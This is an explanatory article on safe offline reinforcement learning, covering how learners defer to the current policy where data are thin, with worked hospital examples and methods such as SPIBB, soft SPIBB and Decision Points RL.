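# Deferring to the Current Policy When Improvement Cannot Be Certified: Abstention in Safe Reinforcement Learning

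## What deferring to the current policy means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. In its best-known form, the program tries an action, observes the result and adjusts. Hospitals can rarely let a program experiment on patients this way, but they do have years of records of what their doctors did and how the patients fared. In *offline* (or *batch*) reinforcement learning, the program must use a fixed set of records like these to propose a better way of making decisions, and it cannot collect more.

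Such records are uneven. Doctors give one drug to thousands of patients and another to a handful, so for many decisions there is too little data to show that a proposed change would improve on existing practice. A learner that *defers* leaves those decisions to whoever made them before and recommends a change only where the data support it.

### States, values and advantages

A *state* is the information available when a decision is made, which for a patient might be age, blood pressure and the drugs already given. An *action* is one of the available choices, a *reward* is a number that scores the result, and a *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *current policy* is the way people (or an older system) decide now. It produced the data, and a proposed policy has to beat it. In papers it is usually called the behaviour policy or the baseline policy.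 It is normally a mixture, because two doctors facing the same state may choose differently. Learning depends on this variation, because if every patient in a state got the same drug, the data would contain no information about any other drug in that state.

The value of a state, as Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it, is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward under a given policy. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the later rewards:

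V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a, regardless of what the policy would have selected, and all later actions follow the policy. For the current policy, the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's *advantage*, the expected gain from taking that action once and then following the policy.

V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the current policy takes each action. An average cannot exceed all of the values it averages, so in every state at least one action has an advantage of zero or more. The same is true of averages computed from recorded data, so a learner that searches for an action that seems to match or beat the current policy will find one in every state it has data on, however little.

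*Safe policy improvement* is the attempt to learn from fixed data without making things worse. In the formulation of *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner must return a new policy that satisfies

Pr( ρ(new) ≥ ρ(current) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ρ is a policy's expected return in the true environment, ζ is a margin and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Because of the margin, a policy can meet the condition without improving anything. A learner that defers in every state meets it perfectly, since the new policy and the current one are then the same. The hard part is to find changes worth making and still meet it. A *certificate* is a statistical statement, with its error probability, that a change or a whole policy is better than the current policy, or not worse by more than a margin.

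### Four groups of patients

For example, in a small invented record, each patient gets one decision, between the usual treatment and another one, and the reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. There are no later rewards to discount (γ = 0), so Q is a treatment's recovery rate and V is the recovery rate of everyone in the state.

| State | Usual treatment | Other treatment | All patients (V) | Advantage of "other" | Promised extra recoveries |
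|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240/400 (60%) | 150/200 (75%) | 390/600 (65.0%) | +10.0 points | 60 |
| B | 266/380 (70%) | 16/20 (80%) | 282/400 (70.5%) | +9.5 points | 38 |
| C | 150/300 (50%) | 153/300 (51%) | 303/600 (50.5%) | +0.5 points | 3 |
| D | 80/200 (40%) | 3/3 (100%) | 83/203 (40.9%) | +59.1 points | 120 |
| Total | | | 1,058/1,803 (58.7%) | | 221 |

The other treatment has the higher recovery rate in all four states, so a learner that always picks the action with the best observed results would prescribe it to every patient. The last column shows the estimated gain from that policy. In state A, 390 of 600 patients recovered; at the other treatment's rate of 75 percent, 450 would have, a gain of 60. Across all 1,803 patients, the estimated gain is 221 recoveries, which would raise the overall recovery rate from 59 to 71 percent. (Estimating how a new policy would perform from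 data that the current policy produced is called *off-policy evaluation*, and this is its crudest form.) But more than half of the estimated gain, 120 recoveries, comes from state D, where the other treatment's recovery rate is based on only three patients.

Using the table also means assuming that patients in the same state are comparable. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally states this assumption as unconfoundedness, which means that among patients in the same state, the treatment received is independent of how the patient would have fared on either one. This may not hold in a real hospital. If doctors had reserved the other treatment for the sturdier patients in A, part of the 15-point gap would be due to the patients rather than the treatment, and no number of records would reveal this.

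### Why the best-looking action is often a lucky one

Suppose that the other treatment in D is no better than the usual one and cures 40 percent of patients. Three patients in a row would still recover with probability 0.4³, or about 6 percent. The learner searches many states, and with twenty like D, each with three such patients, there is a 73 percent chance that all three patients recover in at least one of them. A learner that goes by recovery rates will pick the treatment wherever that happens. The estimate in D is also fragile, since one more patient who failed to recover on the other treatment would reduce the promised gain there from 120 to 70, compared with a drop from 60 to 58.5 in A.

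Rashidinejad and colleagues give a simple example with a single state. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each alternative gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the record contains only one trial of an alternative, and that trial gave 1, the learner estimates the alternative's value as 1 and chooses it. A larger record does not by itself fix this. They prove that for any record of 500 or more decisions, there is a problem in which the current policy takes the best action over 90 percent of the time and the learner still loses, on average, almost 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

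*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) explains why overestimating policies' values can be more harmful than underestimating them. It bounds the loss from choosing a policy by estimated value with a sum of two terms. The first is small if there is some good policy whose value the learner does not much underestimate. The second is the largest overestimate of any policy. The learner can therefore undervalue most policies and still choose well, but a single large overestimate can ruin the choice. Economists and statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse, and it can arise without neural networks or any other approximation. Buckman and colleagues expect it to matter in practice because most real tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and the data cover most policies poorly. A policy ranked first because of noise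 is then probably a bad one.

Good data on the current policy do not help much with this. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) gives an example with only two policies, in which the learner needs accurate estimates of both the better and the worse one. In state D, the records of 200 patients give a quite accurate estimate of how well the usual treatment works, but the learner still chooses wrongly if the three patients who received the other treatment were lucky.

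The same thing happens in simulation. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, trained an ordinary batch learner on records from a grid of 25 cells with four moves in each. It improved on the current policy on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. Their explanation is that the current policy made some moves so rarely that even a large record held only one or two instances of them, and the learner based its plans on those.

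One remedy is to lower the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. A learner that can experiment instead raises the value of unfamiliar actions so that it will try them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this approach reverses on fixed data, where no trial will correct the inflated estimate. The *pessimistic* learner subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records of an action grows. In the single-state version of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the penalty is √(log(2k/δ) / 2n), for k actions and n records of the action. With each state in the table treated as a separate problem and δ = 0.05, the penalty lowers the estimate for the other treatment in D from 100 percent to about 15 and the estimate for the usual one from 40 percent to about 30, so the learner chooses the usual treatment.

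Pessimism fixes the problem in D, but it differs from deferring because the pessimistic learner still prescribes a treatment in every state. In D it prescribes the usual treatment to everyone, including the few patients whom a doctor would have treated differently, possibly for a reason not in the record. In C both treatments have 300 records and lose the same 8.5 points, so the learner prescribes the other treatment to everyone because it had three more recoveries. A learner that defers can leave the treatment decisions in both groups to the doctors.

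### How much to hand back

Deferral can apply to a whole policy, to a state, or to the probability of a single action.

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) accepts or rejects a whole policy, returning either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found". A recent example for language models uses best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. The selection rule in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) moves to a larger N only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement, valid for all the candidates at once, is above zero. Otherwise it stays at N = 1, which is the unmodified model. For the patients in the table, this kind of rule offers the other treatment either to all 1,803 or only to those who already get it. Rejecting the policy because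 of D gives up the well-supported gain in A, while accepting it because of A exposes everyone in D to the other treatment.

Deferring state by state avoids that trade-off. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that recommends an action in some states, called decision points, and defers in the rest. It could recommend the change in A and defer in D. Such a learner may defer in most states. On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it deferred more than 95 percent of the time.

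Laroche and colleagues defer on individual actions instead of whole states. Where the record has too few instances of an action in a state, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the current policy does, and the learner can adjust how often the policy takes the other actions. In D, the other treatment would keep its share of 3 in 203. Since there are only two treatments, the usual one would keep its 200 in 203, which is the same as deferring in D altogether. The two approaches would differ if doctors in A also gave 2 percent of their patients a third treatment with hardly any records. The action-level learner would preserve that 2 percent and give the remaining 98 percent the best of the well-recorded treatments. A state-level learner that recommended a treatment in A would recommend it for all patients there.

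The finer method has two drawbacks. It outputs a complete policy, and a doctor reading it cannot tell copied probabilities from learned ones unless the copies are marked. The learner also has to know the probabilities it copies, and Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody can expect to have doctors' behaviour written down as a function. A learner that outputs an explicit "defer" doesn't need this function, but a doctor has to be there to decide.

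### Thin data and small differences

Keeping the current policy seems reasonable in both states C and D, but for different reasons. In D, the learner has data on only three patients who received the alternative treatment. All three recovered, which gives an exact 95 percent interval of 29 to 100 percent for the recovery rate, so switching the 200 patients on the usual treatment might lose about 22 recoveries or gain 120. In C, the learner has data on 600 patients, and the estimated difference between the treatments is one percentage point, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 points worse to 9 points better. A useful gain is still possible, but the data don't show clear evidence of one.

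B belongs with D, although its 10-point gap looks similar to A's 15-point gap. With twenty patients, B's interval runs from 8 points worse to 28 points better and so includes zero, whereas A's interval (7 to 23 points better) excludes it.

The two reasons call for different tests. A *count threshold* is the number of times an action must appear in a state before the learner may recommend it there. It makes the learner defer in D, and also in B if it is set above 20. No sensible threshold makes the learner defer in C, because both treatments there have 300 records. To defer in C, the learner also needs a rule for which gains are too small to matter. Deferring in D may be causing avoidable deaths, and a trial of the other treatment would show whether it is. In C, a trial would need far more patients and would probably find little difference.

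The method of Sawarni and colleagues handles each reason separately. Their policies answer "treat", "do not treat" or "\*", and an abstention is scored as the average of the two outcomes plus a small bonus p. The better of two actions beats their average by half the difference between them, so abstaining scores highest whenever the difference is below 2p. By the estimates in the table, a bonus of just over half a point makes abstention the best answer in C, while A would require more than 7.5 points. To deal with uncertainty, the learner collects every policy whose estimated value is close to the highest, and permits abstention only for patients on whom one of these policies disagrees with the policy estimated to be best. Unlike the other methods, this one values "\*" as a coin toss between the two actions plus the bonus, rather than as the current policy. The difference matters for a hospital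 because in A a coin toss would cure 67.5 percent of patients, compared with the doctors' 65 percent.

### Origins

The idea began outside reinforcement learning. Sawarni and colleagues trace it to Chow, who showed in 1970 that a classifier should decline to classify whenever its risk of error exceeds the penalty for declining. In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner that cannot predict must report this rather than guess. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues let policy learners return nothing, and by 2018 Madras and colleagues were studying classifiers that pass cases to an expert. In 2019 Laroche and colleagues published baseline bootstrapping, which copies the baseline policy's probabilities, and credited "knows what it knows" learning as its inspiration. Straitouri and colleagues in 2021 and Joshi and colleagues in 2022 studied learners that defer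 to the current policy when uncertain, but without theoretical guarantees. Decision Points RL, which Sharma and colleagues circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, combines an explicit "defer" with a guarantee of safe policy improvement.

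## Keeping the current policy for rarely tried actions

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) looked for a policy that departs from the current one where the data are good and follows it elsewhere, instead of accepting or rejecting a new policy as a whole. Their learner builds a model of the environment from the recorded data by estimating the probability of each next state for every state and action. Each estimate has an error bound inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. Many environments fit within these bounds, and with high probability the true one is among them.

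### Judging both policies in the same environment

The usual test compares a new policy's return in the worst possible environment with the current policy's return in the best one. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. Both policies pass through the same poorly recorded state. If things turn out well there, the new policy earns 11 and the current one 10; if they turn out badly, the new policy earns −9 and the current one −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The current policy would also fail if compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

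Their alternative evaluates both policies in the same environment ξ and looks for the policy π whose smallest gain is largest:

max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(current, ξ) ]

This amounts to minimizing the *robust baseline regret*, the most a policy could underperform the current one. The current policy has zero regret, so the solution's regret is at most zero. If the true environment lies within the error bounds, the solution is therefore at least as good as the current policy.

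The solution may have to choose actions at random. Another of their examples has two possible environments and two actions. One action gains 1 over the current policy in the first environment and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain on its own, but a policy that takes each half the time gains 1/2 in both environments.

The criterion is also hard to compute. To find the worst environment for a single policy, a learner can work backwards through the states and assume the worst at each one. This doesn't work for the difference between two policies' returns, because a bad outcome in a later state lowers both. Whether it widens or narrows the gap depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which in turn depends on what the learner has assumed about earlier states. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm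 solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding the environment where one given policy compares worst with the current policy is NP-hard.

The problem becomes tractable if the model is exact for the actions that the current policy takes, because the current policy's return is then a fixed number. Their practical algorithm assumes this. In simulations of a website's customers and of a battery that trades electricity, it usually did better than the alternatives, especially with little data, although the averages come from only 40 and 5 runs. But the algorithm is designed for a current policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and doctors don't always do that. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the current policy sometimes takes every action, the assumption removes every error bound, so the algorithm treats its whole model as exact.

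### Copying the rare probabilities

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimization by limiting which policies the learner may consider. Their method, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), has five steps:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state, and estimate from the record what it leads to.
2. Mark every state-action pair that has fewer than N∧ records.
3. Estimate the action values of the latest policy, starting with the current one.
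4. In each state, copy the current policy's probability for every marked action, and give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The repetition is necessary because a change in one state alters the values of the states that lead to it. In a state where every action is marked, the new policy is the same as the current one.

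For example, suppose a fifth group of patients, E, has three possible treatments and the threshold is 50. As in the other groups, there is only one decision, so one round is enough.

| Treatment | Recovered | Current policy | SPIBB (Πb) | Variant (Π≤b) | Soft version (budget 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72/120 (60%) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Second | 42/60 (70%) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.68 |
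| Third | 10/20 (50%) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated recovery rate | | 62% | 68% | 70% | 67% |

The third treatment has only 20 records, so SPIBB copies its probability of 0.1 from the current policy. The second has the better recovery rate of the two well-recorded treatments and gets the remaining 0.9. The threshold does not test whether the second treatment is better than the first. The 95 percent interval for the difference in their recovery rates runs from about 5 points worse to 25 points better for the second, but SPIBB still moves every patient from the first treatment to the second.

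The original version, which Laroche and colleagues call Πb-SPIBB, carries a guarantee of safe policy improvement at confidence level 1 − δ, with a margin of

ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ) − (estimated improvement)

where Vmax is the largest possible size of a return, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues gives a similar bound for a learner that trusts its model everywhere, but that bound depends on the worst-recorded pair in the data, and a single pair with one record makes it useless. In SPIBB's bound, N∧ is a number that the user sets.

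The proof treats the copied actions as part of the environment. The learner then chooses only among unmarked actions, and the outcome of each choice includes whatever the current policy does in marked pairs before the next choice. Because the current policy produced the record, the record also includes these stretches of copied actions, and it contains at least N∧ instances of every choice still open to the learner.

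The variant Π≤b-SPIBB can lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. In group E it drops the third treatment because of its 50 percent recovery rate. With 20 patients, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from 27 to 73 percent, so the third treatment could be as good as the second. If 16 of the 20 had recovered, both versions would have kept the treatment's probability at 0.1. The variant has no guarantee, because it relies on the kind of estimate that SPIBB was designed to avoid.

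It nevertheless did better in most of the experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment 100,000 times because the quality of a learned policy varies a lot from one record to the next, and they also reported the average of the worst 1 percent of runs. On their 25-cell grid, Π≤b outperformed the current policy even by this measure, and Πb did slightly worse than Π≤b. A learner that maximized its worst-case return without reference to the current policy learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of heading for the goal.

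The variant's advantage seems to come from the current policy being fairly good. A good policy rarely takes bad actions, so dropping a rare action that looks bad is usually right. When the researchers collected the data with random moves instead, rarity no longer suggested that an action was bad, and Πb did slightly better. In a hospital, a treatment may be rare because it suits only a few unusual patients, and dropping it could harm them.

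How much SPIBB helps also depends on the policy it starts from. Experiments in randomly generated environments with 50 states varied the current policy's performance between random choice and the optimum. When the current policy was 90 percent of the way to the optimum, only the two SPIBB versions were safe in the worst 1 percent of runs. At 10 percent, almost any change was an improvement, and an ordinary learner did better than SPIBB on small datasets, both on average and in the worst runs. Established medical practice is presumably closer to the 90 percent case. All these experiments used thresholds of around 5 to 20 records, far too low for the formula to give a useful guarantee, so the good results are evidence only of how the method performs in practice.

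### Carrying out a copied probability

Taken literally, SPIBB's policy for group E randomly assigns 90% of patients to the second treatment and 10% to the third. The third treatment has the lowest recovery rate in the record, and the policy assigns it only because the learner has too little data to drop it. A clinic would have trouble following this policy, because few doctors would be willing to give patients that reason for their treatment.

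The lottery also does not reproduce what the doctors did. They gave the third treatment to 20 particular patients, perhaps because of an unrecorded allergy, and the lottery would give it to 20 others. The lottery is equivalent to the doctors' choices only if the unconfoundedness assumption holds.

A more faithful way to carry out the policy is to let the doctor decide first whether a patient needs the third treatment, as before, and to give everyone else the second. Nobody has to assign treatments at random, and patients with an unrecorded reason for the third treatment still get it. The share stays at 10 percent only if doctors keep choosing the third treatment for the same patients. They may choose differently once they know that the alternative is always the second treatment rather than usually the first.

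### Spending an error budget

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With 49 records, an action's probability cannot change at all, and with 50 it can drop to zero. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget ε for each state. The new policy π must satisfy

Σ e(x, a) · | π(a|x) − π_b(a|x) | ≤ ε

where the sum is over the actions a in state x, π_b is the current policy, and e(x, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Moving probability from one action to another therefore costs the amount moved times the sum of the two error bounds. Large changes are possible between well-recorded actions and small ones between poorly recorded actions. SPIBB is the special case in which marked pairs have an infinite error.

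For group E on its own, with δ = 0.05, their formula gives error bounds of 0.28, 0.40 and 0.69 for the three treatments. The fast version of their algorithm starts with the third treatment, which looks worst, and moves its probability to the action with the largest gain per unit of error. If the total allowed error is 0.3, moving all 0.1 to the second treatment uses 0.11, and the remaining 0.19 is enough to move another 0.28 from the first treatment to the second. The algorithm drops the third treatment, even though it has the least data, because moving such a small probability uses little of the allowed error. The original SPIBB would serve a clinic better if the clinic had an unrecorded reason for using the third treatment.

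In the random environments, with a strong current policy, the soft version outperformed SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. Nadjahi and colleagues also tested it on a simulated helicopter that has to fly towards a corner of its area, using a neural network to estimate the action values. With the best setting, the worst 10 percent of runs scored higher on average than the current policy did across all its runs.

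The theory behind the soft version is weaker. Nadjahi and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget loses at most εVmax / (1 − γ) if its average advantage over the current policy, computed in the model, is at least zero in every state. For group E, this would allow a loss of 30 percentage points, against an estimated gain of 5. In the random environments they used a budget of 2, which makes the limit at least 2Vmax. No two policies can differ by more than 2Vmax, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

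Their algorithm meets the advantage condition if it stops after one round of improvement. For the full algorithm, they assume instead that the error bound for the next state and action is, on average, less than 1/γ times the current one, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Suppose an action appears 100 times in the record and leads with equal probability to four states. Each state then gets about 25 of those visits, so its error bound is about twice as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of less than 1.06. For any discount factor above 0, an action with enough possible outcomes violates the assumption, so the full algorithm is not provably safe.

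Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by building the advantage condition into the algorithm. In their experiments on two benchmarks, however, the best performer was another variant that, like Π≤b, has no guarantee. They also found that the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their guarantees become useful.

Using known structure in the problem can reduce the need for data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) adapts SPIBB to problems in which each part of the state depends on only a few others. If a drug's effect on blood pressure does not depend on age, for instance, patients of all ages can count towards the same estimate. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) reports that such learners can find better policies with orders of magnitude less data than learners that ignore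 the structure. But if the drug does act differently in older patients, the pooled counts will make the learner overconfident.

### Estimating the current policy

The main practical objection to SPIBB is that it needs the probabilities with which doctors choose each action, and nobody has written these down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from recorded decisions. The estimated probability of an action in a given state is its share of the decisions recorded there, and in a state with no records every action gets the same probability. For group E this gives 120/200, 60/200 and 20/200, the probabilities in the table.

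The estimates are least precise, relative to their size, for the rare actions that SPIBB copies. A share of 20 in 200 is compatible with a true probability of 6 to 15 percent. An error of a few percentage points in a small share has little effect in a single decision, but errors can add up when patients go through many decisions, because each decision affects which states come next.

Simão and colleagues prove that if an algorithm is safe with the true probabilities, then with the estimated ones its margin grows from ζ to

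ζ + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2N )

and its error probability from δ to δ + 2δ′. Here Rmax is the largest possible size of a single reward and N is the number of trajectories, which for a hospital means patients rather than decisions. A thousand measurements from ten patients count as ten, since each patient's later states depend on the earlier ones.

No setting of the algorithm can reduce the extra term. Otherwise, a learner could take an empty record, assume that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a safe improvement on that policy. The term can also be large, reaching 55 percent of the largest possible difference between two policies with 50 states, 4 actions, 1,000 trajectories and δ′ = 0.05. The theorem covers Πb-SPIBB, but it does not repair the failed guarantee of the original soft version. The proof also treats the estimated policy as though it had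 produced the record, although the learner computed that policy from the record.

In experiments the estimates worked much better than the theorem suggests. In the 50-state environments, learners with estimated probabilities did slightly better on average than those with the true ones, though with small records their worst runs were about as bad as those of the estimated policy itself. The helicopter was a harder test, because its position and velocity vary continuously and the same state almost never recurs. Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the current policy's actions and generated 1,000 records of each size:

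| Policy | Average return, 3,000 steps | Better than current | Average return, 10,000 steps | Better than current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2.27 | 50% | 2.27 | 50% |
| Neural estimate of it | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3% |
| SPIBB, true probabilities | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% |
| SPIBB, estimated | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% |
| Soft version, true probabilities | 2.99 | 99% | 3.54 | 100% |
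| Soft version, estimated | 2.48 | 76% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Pessimistic learner | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 88% |

The current policy scores 50 percent against itself because the evaluations are noisy. With 10,000 recorded steps, SPIBB improved on the current policy in nearly every run, even though it copied from an estimate of that policy that was clearly worse than the policy itself. With 3,000 steps, using the estimate instead of the true probabilities removed almost all of SPIBB's gain. The pessimistic learner, which doesn't need this estimate, did far worse on the small records.

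The simulated current policy based its actions only on the helicopter's position and velocity, and the learner had data on both. Doctors also respond to things that are not recorded, such as how ill a patient looks.

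## Building a learner that can answer "defer"

Decision Points RL (DPRL), Sharma and colleagues' method, returns DEFER instead of copying the doctors' probabilities. The doctor who then decides can consider anything about the patient, including what is not in the record. Sharma and colleagues want the remaining recommendations to be few enough for a clinician to review.

The idea of a decision point is a few years older. Zhang's 2020 Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Batch Reinforcement Learning*, started from the intuition that a fixed dataset can support improvements only in some states. Zhang and others published a version for intensive care in 2022. Sharma and colleagues describe that version as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees.

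### Which actions the learner may recommend

The learner first estimates how well the current policy does. To compute V̂(s) for each state s, it takes every patient who was ever in s, adds up each patient's discounted rewards from the first visit to s onward, and averages the sums. It computes Q̂(s, a) the same way from the patients who received action a in s, starting from the first time they received it there. Each patient counts once in each average, however often they return to the state. This step needs no model of the illness.

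An action a is allowed in state s if it meets two conditions:

n(s, a) ≥ N∧ and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in the record in that state, and N∧ is the count threshold. A state with at least one allowed action is a decision point, and in every other state the learner returns DEFER. With a threshold of 50, the four groups of patients come out as follows:

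| State | V̂ | Usual treatment | Other treatment | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.0% | 400 records, 60%: below V̂ | 200 records, 75%: allowed | Other |
| B | 70.5% | 380 records, 70%: below V̂ | 20 records, 80%: too few | DEFER |
| C | 50.5% | 300 records, 50%: below V̂ | 300 records, 51%: allowed | Other |
| D | 40.9% | 200 records, 40%: below V̂ | 3 records, 100%: too few | DEFER |

The estimated gain is now 63 recoveries, compared with 221 for the learner that always picks the best-looking treatment. The doctors still choose the treatment for all 603 patients in B and D.

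Of the 63 recoveries, 60 come from A. In C, the learner moves 300 patients to the other treatment for an estimated gain of three recoveries. The advantage there is only 0.005, but the learner acts on it because its rule compares two point estimates and ignores their uncertainty. Based on the 95 percent interval for the difference between the treatments, the move could lose about 21 recoveries or gain about 27. If 149 patients had recovered on the other treatment instead of 153, the learner would have recommended the usual treatment to everyone in C, and chance alone typically changes a count like this by eight or nine.

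No result in C could have produced a DEFER, because both treatments are above the threshold and one of them always matches or beats the average. DPRL defers when the better-looking actions have too few records, but never because the actions are about equally good. Sawarni and colleagues' learner can abstain when differences are small, and they also describe abstention as a hedge against small shifts between the recorded population and a later one. A slightly different mix of patients could easily reverse the one-point difference in C.

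The threshold also leaves a gap in D. It applies only to the action that the learner recommends, but V̂ includes the patients on every other action, however few they are. Suppose that only one of the three patients on the other treatment had recovered. V̂ would then be 81/203, or 39.9 percent, and the usual treatment, with 200 records and a recovery rate of 40 percent, would pass. The learner would recommend it for everyone, which would mean abandoning a treatment with only three records. If that treatment cured 60 percent of patients, there would still be a 35 percent chance that at most one of three recovered. The immediate loss would be small because so few patients were getting the treatment, but the hospital would also stop collecting data on it.

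Something similar happens in group E, where the second treatment has 60 records and a 70 percent recovery rate, compared with 62 percent for the whole group. DPRL recommends it to all 200 patients, including the 20 who received the third treatment. SPIBB would have preserved the third treatment's share.

### Why rare later states need not block a change

In A, the learner has 200 records of the treatment it recommends. But in most illnesses doctors make further decisions after a treatment, and patients who start in the same state soon end up in different ones. Suppose the 200 patients had gone on to 100 different conditions, two in each, and doctors then chose between two further treatments. Should the learner still trust the 75 percent?

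A pessimistic learner that works backwards from the later states would not. It has at most two records of any action in each of the 100 conditions. With δ = 0.05, the penalty described earlier for the single-state problem would lower each estimate by about 105 percentage points, which is more than the whole scale. The learner would therefore value all 100 conditions at zero, and so also the treatment that led to them.

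DPRL averages the outcomes of the 200 patients directly, which still gives 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 69 to 81 percent. Each of the 100 conditions contributes its two outcomes to the average, and the learner doesn't have to estimate each condition's value separately. The abstract of the published 2025 paper describes this as using sparsely visited states "for trajectory-based value estimates". The 2024 preprint said only that the method still uses data from those states.

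The average is the right estimate because doctors made the later decisions in the record and will make them again where the learner defers. A learner that prescribed treatments in all 100 conditions could not use this average, because the outcomes would then depend on its own untested choices.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented problem that starts with a choice of three actions. The best action leads to a "forest" of good states that each appear rarely in the record. A risky action leads to a similar forest of bad states. The current policy usually takes a safe but mediocre action that leads down a road between the two. PQI, a pessimistic method that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, gives the good forest a low value because its states are rare, even though the record contains enough journeys through it to show that the results are good. Lowering PQI's threshold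 for coverage could make it take the risky action instead. In simulations, the average of PQI's worst 5 percent of runs stayed poor even with fairly large datasets.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a different approach, fails on a companion problem. CQL keeps a learner close to the recorded behaviour by lowering the estimated values of actions that the current policy seldom takes. Of the problem's ten actions, one is the best, one is mediocre but common in the record, and eight are disastrous in ways that are hard to detect from a small sample. With a strong penalty, CQL chooses the mediocre action, and with a weak penalty it sometimes chooses a disastrous action. DPRL can exclude the disastrous actions by their counts and then choose between the other two by their results. This works only if the best action's count has reached the threshold.

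### Planning across several decisions

The averages V̂ and Q̂ describe what happens if doctors make all the later decisions. But if the patient reaches another decision point, the learner will make some of those decisions itself, and this can change which action is best now. DPRL-D, the version of DPRL for a finite list of states, accounts for this by planning over the decision points alone.

It does so with a *semi-Markov decision process*, a model in which the time between one decision and the next can vary. Each step of the model begins with an action at a decision point and ends at the patient's next decision point. Everything in between, including the decisions that doctors make in deferred states, is part of the step. For every decision point s and action a, the learner estimates three things from the recorded stretches that began with a in s:

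- P̃(s′|s, a), the share of the stretches that ended at decision point s′;
- R̃(s, a), the average discounted reward collected along the way;
- γ̃(s, a, s′), the average of γᵏ over the stretches that ended at s′, where k is the number of time steps each one took.

The last of these replaces the usual discount factor, so that a reward the patient reaches slowly counts for less. The learner then runs *policy iteration*. It begins with the allowed action that has the highest Q̂ in each decision point, calculates the value of the resulting policy in the model, and switches to the action that maximizes

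R̃(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′|s, a) · γ̃(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum is over the next decision points s′ and only allowed actions are eligible. It repeats the last two steps until the values stop changing.

For example, take a decision point F with two allowed treatments, fluids and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The discount factor is 0.9, and patients collect no reward before the next decision. Of 100 patients who received fluids in F, 40 reached decision point G after one time step, 20 reached G after three, and 40 reached decision point H after two. The estimates for fluids are then:

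| Next decision point | P̃ | γ̃ | Value at first | Value after a change in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.6 | 0.843 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| H | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of fluids in F | | | 0.567 | 0.617 |

If the vasopressor is worth 0.59 and does not lead to G, the learner prefers it at first. Once the learner has found a better treatment for patients in G, fluids become the better choice in F. A learner that looked only one decision ahead would miss this change.

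Planning cannot find some good combinations of changes because the learner draws up its list of allowed actions beforehand, using the results under the current policy. If fluids had been slightly worse than average in F while doctors were still treating patients badly in G, the learner would leave fluids off the list and could not add them back after improving treatment in G. Each change on the list does, however, have some support of its own.

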